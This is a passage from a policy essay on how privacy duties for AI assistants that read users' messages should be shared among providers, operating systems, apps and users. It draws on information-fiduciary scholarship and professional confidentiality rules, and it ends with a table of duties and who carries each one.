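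This freedom matters a great deal to some users. The EDPB's guidelines suggest that disabled people could benefit most from voice assistants, since they may find ordinary interfaces difficult. Someone with a brain injury may need software to remind her that her sister is ill before she calls her. A rule that made her ask her sister for consent would add a burden that people with good memories do not face. A filter that removed health information would also disadvantage her, because it would remove what she most needs to remember.

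This argument is convincing about reading and remembering. It justifies letting Ana keep private notes about what people tell her, perhaps for years if she needs them. It doesn't justify training on those notes or combining them with other users' notes, since neither helps Ana remember. The comparison with a secretary even supports a duty on the provider, because most people would expect a secretary who opened the sister's letter to keep quiet about it and would be appalled if he copied it for his own use.

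Duties should therefore restrict the provider's uses of the data more than Ana's. She should still be careful about sharing a diagnosis with her manager, as she would without an assistant. Disabled users should not have to prove their disability to a messaging app. Few people will need a special exemption if everyone can have private help with reading and remembering.

### Loyalty to the user

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes treating some technology companies much as the law treats doctors and lawyers, because people have to trust these companies with sensitive information but cannot easily check how they use it. He calls such companies information fiduciaries and argues that they should not use the information against the people who entrusted it to them. In later work, he describes their duties of care, confidentiality and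 loyalty.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Lina Khan and David Pozen, 2019) questions the idea that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the users whose data they hold. It argues that a company cannot easily be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting their data, especially since its directors also have duties to shareholders. This objection is strongest for companies that sell advertising. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to exploit its users' data, though it may still want the data for training.

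Loyalty to Ana would help her sister whenever their interests coincide. Neither of them wants the provider to leak the email or use it to sell advertisements. But loyalty gives the assistant no reason to refuse a request from Ana that goes against someone else's interests. If she quarrels with a friend and asks for every embarrassing thing he has ever written, a perfectly loyal assistant will look for it. It might also help her work out from scattered remarks whether a colleague is pregnant.

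Confidentiality is more useful to third parties. A lawyer keeps a client's file secret, so if the file contains information about the client's sister, the lawyer's duty to the client protects her too. Lawyers also owe some duties directly to outsiders. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who receives a document clearly sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender, even if the client would prefer silence. A profession can evidently combine loyalty to clients with limited duties to other people.

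In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin argues that companies using algorithms owe a duty to the wider public as well as to their customers. They must not shift the harms of their business onto others, which he compares to polluting. This duty fits third parties such as Ana's sister better than the fiduciary model does, because she bears part of the risk while Ana gets a convenient assistant and the provider gets a customer.

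### Who should carry each duty

Providers should have the most duties, because they decide what the software captures, stores and reuses. Operating systems can enforce choices that no app or assistant can enforce alone. Apps can identify which messages are private or due to disappear. Users should be responsible mainly for what they send to other people and for records they hold at work, because they can control both without understanding how the software works.

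| Duty | Who should carry it | What others need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling third parties | The messaging app, through a sign in the chat | The operating system tells the app about the assistant, and the provider publishes information for non-users |
| Obtaining consent | The user for recording private calls, and the provider for training | The app makes it easy to ask before a call |
| Capturing only what the task needs | The provider | The operating system lets users share a single window |
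| Short retention | The provider | The app passes on the deadlines of disappearing messages |
| No training on captured messages | The provider | Nothing, because the user's settings should not affect it |
| No profiles of third parties | The provider | The operating system keeps any face or voice recognition on the device |
| Not volunteering or acting on incidental information | The provider | The user checks messages before the assistant sends them |
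| Honouring opt-outs | The operating system, including for its own assistant | The app passes on the sender's choice, and the provider respects it |
| Access and deletion | The provider | The user passes on requests about notes that only she can open |
| Protecting records under professional secrecy | The user, or her employer if she has one | The provider accepts a binding duty of secrecy or keeps out of those records |
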